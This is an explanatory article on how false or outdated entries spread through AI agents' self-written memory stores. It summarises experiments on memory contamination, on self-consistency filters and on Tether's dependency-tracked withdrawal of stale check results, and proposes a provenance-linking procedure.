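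One model, Gemma 3 27B, ended with a mostly false store in 10 of the 20 runs that began with a single false record out of ten. This is more worrying than a store that starts 90 per cent false and stays that way, which is not very surprising.

Four of the five smaller models were "self-cleaning" on average, meaning they wrote false answers less often than the share of false records in the store would suggest. Their stores still ended up mostly false in 68 to 82 per cent of runs. The outcome seems to be decided very early. In a first set of 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen by the second step predicted the result in 12, and the researchers could not explain why it happened so soon. In two runs with Gemma, seven of the eight records the agent retrieved first were false. In one run it answered with the true figure anyway, then wrote the truth 148 times out of 150. In the other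 it repeated the false figure and never wrote the truth. The two runs used different invented companies, and the choice of company and figures affected the results more than the choice of model, so the difference was not pure chance.

An invented company is close to the worst case, because the model has no knowledge of its own to check the records against. Chen and colleagues also tested real capital cities. When every retrieved record gave the same wrong city, the models repeated it 71 per cent of the time for the places where their own knowledge was weakest and 41 per cent where it was strongest.

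Random retrieval also made matters worse for a mostly accurate store. Many memory systems instead fetch the records most similar to the question. In tests of this kind of search with two models, stores that began with one false record in ten ended mostly false in 3 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent under random retrieval. The search kept returning the same eight records, which may have kept the agent's new answers out of its input. Stores that began with nine false records in ten all ended mostly false, even with this search.

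Adding correct records helped most when it happened early. The experiment added 15 true records to the store over the 150 steps. When these came first, 20 per cent of runs ended with a mostly false store, compared with 33 per cent when they were spread out, 40 per cent when they came last and 47 per cent without them. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a much larger repeat. Adding one true record to a store of ten multiplies the false share by 10/11, a cut of about 9 per cent, while adding one to a store of 150 cuts it by less than 1 per cent. An agent should therefore check a new claim before building on it, because a correct record added later has less effect on a larger store.

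Models can sometimes still find the true figure in a store of mostly false records. When 90 per cent of the records were false, four models gave the true figure 13 to 23 per cent of the time on a single try, but 63 to 75 per cent of the time at least once in eight tries. Withdrawing the false records could therefore restore the right answer.

Chen and colleagues' agent gave each stored answer the same weight as the records it came from. If it had linked the answers to those records and counted only the original ten, a single false record would have remained one in ten. But counting origins doesn't show which ones are right, so nine false records with separate origins would still outweigh one true record.

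### Asking the same model again

Some designers try to keep errors out by testing each note before storing it. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a filter for mistakes a model makes while taking notes, such as writing that Alice graduated in 2015 when the text says 2012. The filter asks the model five times how strongly the text supports the proposed note, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stores the note if the average is at least 0.7.

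This filter can catch notes that misreport their source. The forum user wrote only that maybe the library had dropped the format, so a model that compares the post with the note "library does not support old format" should give a low score. But if the user is wrong and the note reports him accurately, the note will pass. The filter also needs the original text. If it compared the upgrade plan with the session summary, it would find full support for the claim that 4.2 can't open the files.

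Five favourable answers are not independent confirmation, because they come from one model reading one text. In Zhang and Li's results on invented texts, asking Qwen2.5-32B ten times instead of once reduced the false share of the memory only from 6.9 to 5.6 per cent, and with the three other models it made even less difference. By comparison, the majority of five independent judges, each right 70 per cent of the time, would be right 84 per cent of the time.

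Half of the proposed notes in Zhang and Li's tests were deliberately false. On the invented texts, the filter kept every correct note, and only 1.2 per cent of the notes in memory were false. It did much worse on two sets of real conversations with planted errors, where 34 and 37 per cent of the notes in memory were false. In one of these sets, LoCoMo-Contam, it also rejected 42 per cent of the correct notes, because people often implied a fact or spread it over several remarks.

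These percentages mean that the filter admitted about 29 of 50 correct notes and 15 of 50 false ones, so passing it roughly doubles the odds that a note is accurate. If a tenth of an agent's proposed notes were wrong, the filter would keep about 52 correct notes and 3 wrong ones out of every 100. That would nearly halve the error rate but lose 38 correct notes. With a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the filter kept 68 per cent of the correct notes, and 19 per cent of the notes in the resulting memory were false.

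The conversation tests were also easier than real use because Zhang and Li had put the correct version of each fact into memory beforehand, where the filter could use it. If an agent's memory already held the wrong version, the same filter might reject the correction.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen with a cruder filter, which admitted an answer only if it agreed with most of the records the agent had retrieved. The filter helped when the store began mostly true, but kept corrections out when it began mostly false. In a follow-up with three models, the stores averaged 73 to 93 per cent false without the filter and 99.4 per cent false with it for all three. Chen and colleagues don't claim that this applies to richer filters, and ConsistencyGate at least checks for support from a text. But any filter that relies on the agent's existing notes has some of the same weakness.

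*Beyond Self-Reflection* describes a design closer to an outside review. Different agents carry out the task, a third party writes the lesson, and reviewers must agree unanimously before it goes into memory. Different models should catch some mistakes that one model would repeat, but they still judge the same record of the same task. An agent should therefore record a filter's approval in the note's list of checks, as evidence that the note matches its source, and not count it as another origin.

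### When the reason for an entry fails

No filter can catch an entry that is true when the agent writes it and becomes false later. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that publishes software. In one session it checks a library, the AI model that the library uses and the key that signs the model, and all three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library. Its memory records that the library passed, and the notice about the key doesn't mention the library. An agent that stored facts separately published the library without checking, much as readers of the Iraqi major's report never saw the notice that he was a fabricator.

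Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, adds a field to every stored check result that lists the exact versions of the items the result depends on. The model that writes the memory fills in this field while the relevant documents are still in its input. Whenever the agent consults its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a passing result depends on, directly or through other items, has failed or has a newer version, the program shows that result as unsettled, so the agent knows to check again. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, similarly record the reasons for each belief and retract the belief when a reason fails.

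The test of Tether used 60 simulated histories with 720 requests to publish software, research outputs or manufactured parts. The table shows how often agents published an item even though something it depended on had failed.

| Memory | Such items published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts | 62% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 2.01 |
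| Graphiti, a dated network of facts | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| A-Mem, a set of linked notes | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

With Tether, the agent made 37 per cent fewer checks than one that checked everything, and published 4 of the 1,364 items with a failure further up the chain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna acted as the agent and wrote the memory. The saving came from items unaffected by any failure, so it would be smaller if failures were more common. Withdrawing every passing result as soon as anything failed was just as safe, but needed 32 per cent more checks than Tether.

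The program was better than the model at working out the consequences of a failure. When the researchers gave the agent the linked records and let it do the reasoning, it published 2.6 per cent of the affected items. They also tried writing each withdrawal permanently into the stored notes. The agent then published 2.0 per cent, and the model that maintained the notes changed 53 withdrawn results back to passing. Working out the withdrawals afresh at each reading is safer than writing them into the notes.

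Tether relies on the writer to record what each item rests on. In the main test, users stated this in the same message that asked for the check, and the writer recorded 99.8 per cent of the links. In a smaller test, the agent published 9.4 per cent of the affected items when this information came in an earlier session, and 22.1 per cent when it came in a later one. Across the smaller test, it published 1 of 370 affected items with a complete chain of links and 40 of 81 with a missing link. The writer sees only about ten stored records at a time. When the information had come earlier, it recorded every link whose fact was among those records and no others.

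A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30 per cent of the affected items even in the main setting. It failed to record 22 per cent of the failures that users mentioned only in passing, compared with 1.7 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. Luna did much worse with real security notices for Go libraries. These notices give a range of affected versions, and when a user mentioned one in this way, the writer usually left the old passing results in place. The agent then published two thirds of the versions the notices covered.

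Agents using A-Mem or Graphiti rechecked nearly everything, and in the smaller test they published only 2 to 3 per cent of the affected items, no matter when the information came. Wang and colleagues therefore advise that an agent that must not publish even one bad item should keep checking everything if its links may be incomplete.

Tether also withdraws some results that are still valid, because a newer version of a component triggers a withdrawal even if the old version is fine. This affected 9.6 per cent of the valid results. Passing a new check doesn't clear the trigger, so the agent has to repeat the check every time a later request relies on the result.

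### Merging, counting and withdrawing

Tether handles one kind of dependence, in which an item passes only if everything it rests on passes. A belief is often different, because it can lose one source and still have another. An agent's notes need links for both cases, and the full procedure could work like this:

1. Save each outside input, such as a user's message, a web page or a test result, with its own identifier. Only these inputs can be origins.
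2. When the model writes a claim, have it list the inputs and notes it relied on. Mark each one as necessary to the claim or as separate support for it. A summary needs such a list for every sentence.
3. Look for an existing note that makes the same claim. If there is one, add any new support to that note instead of storing another, and keep the more cautious wording. If the new claim rests only on the old note, add nothing.
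4. To count confirmations, follow the links back to the saved inputs and count each input once. Treat two inputs as one if either copied the other. Count a note without links as having no origin.
5. When an input or a claim proves false or out of date, mark it but keep the text.
6. Each time the agent consults its memory, have a program follow the links from everything marked. It shows a claim as unsettled if the claim has lost something necessary or all of its support. If only some of its support is gone, the program shows the lower count.
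7. Before acting on an unsettled claim, check it again and save the result as a new input.

In the forum post example, the summary would add no support to the agent's first note, which would keep its "may". The upgrade plan makes a different claim, so it would stay as a separate note that rests on the first. If the agent then opened the sample file successfully in version 4.2, it would mark the inference as false, and the plan would become unsettled even though the plan doesn't appear in the test result. The forum post would stay unmarked because its author did have trouble with a file.

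The agent also needs to link its actions to the entries that led to them. If it has already converted 40 files, withdrawing the plan won't change them back, but the user can find which files to restore by using a log that links each conversion to the plan.

None of these experiments tested the whole procedure. Wang and colleagues tested the links and the withdrawals, which need little storage or computation. A link took about 80 bytes, links made up 11 per cent of Tether's store, and following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. Writing them increased the text that the writing model processed by 21 per cent. Wang and colleagues estimate that Tether uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than checking everything if one check takes more than about 5,400 tokens. That assumes twelve requests per history, and the threshold falls as an agent handles more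 requests. Saved web pages would take up far more room than the links.

To merge claims, the agent has to search for matches to every new claim and probably call a model to decide whether two claims are the same. It should merge only when it is sure. "Version 4.2 can't open the old format" and "version 4.2 can't save in the old format" look alike, but merging them would count evidence for one as evidence for the other. Keeping two copies of the same claim does much less harm, since both lead back to the same input and the count of origins stays right.

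Missed links are the most serious problem. If the writer records nine links in ten, a chain of three is complete only 73 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues deleted a tenth of Tether's links at random, the agent published 10.5 per cent of the affected items, and when they deleted a fifth, it published 21.2 per cent. A missing link usually makes the agent too cautious when it counts confirmations, because the claim gets less credit than it deserves, but during a withdrawal it leaves a false claim in memory. The program can treat a note with no links as unsettled from the start, but a note that lists two of its three reasons looks complete. Before an action that it can't undo, such as overwriting the user's only copies, the agent should repeat the check even if its memory shows the claim as settled.
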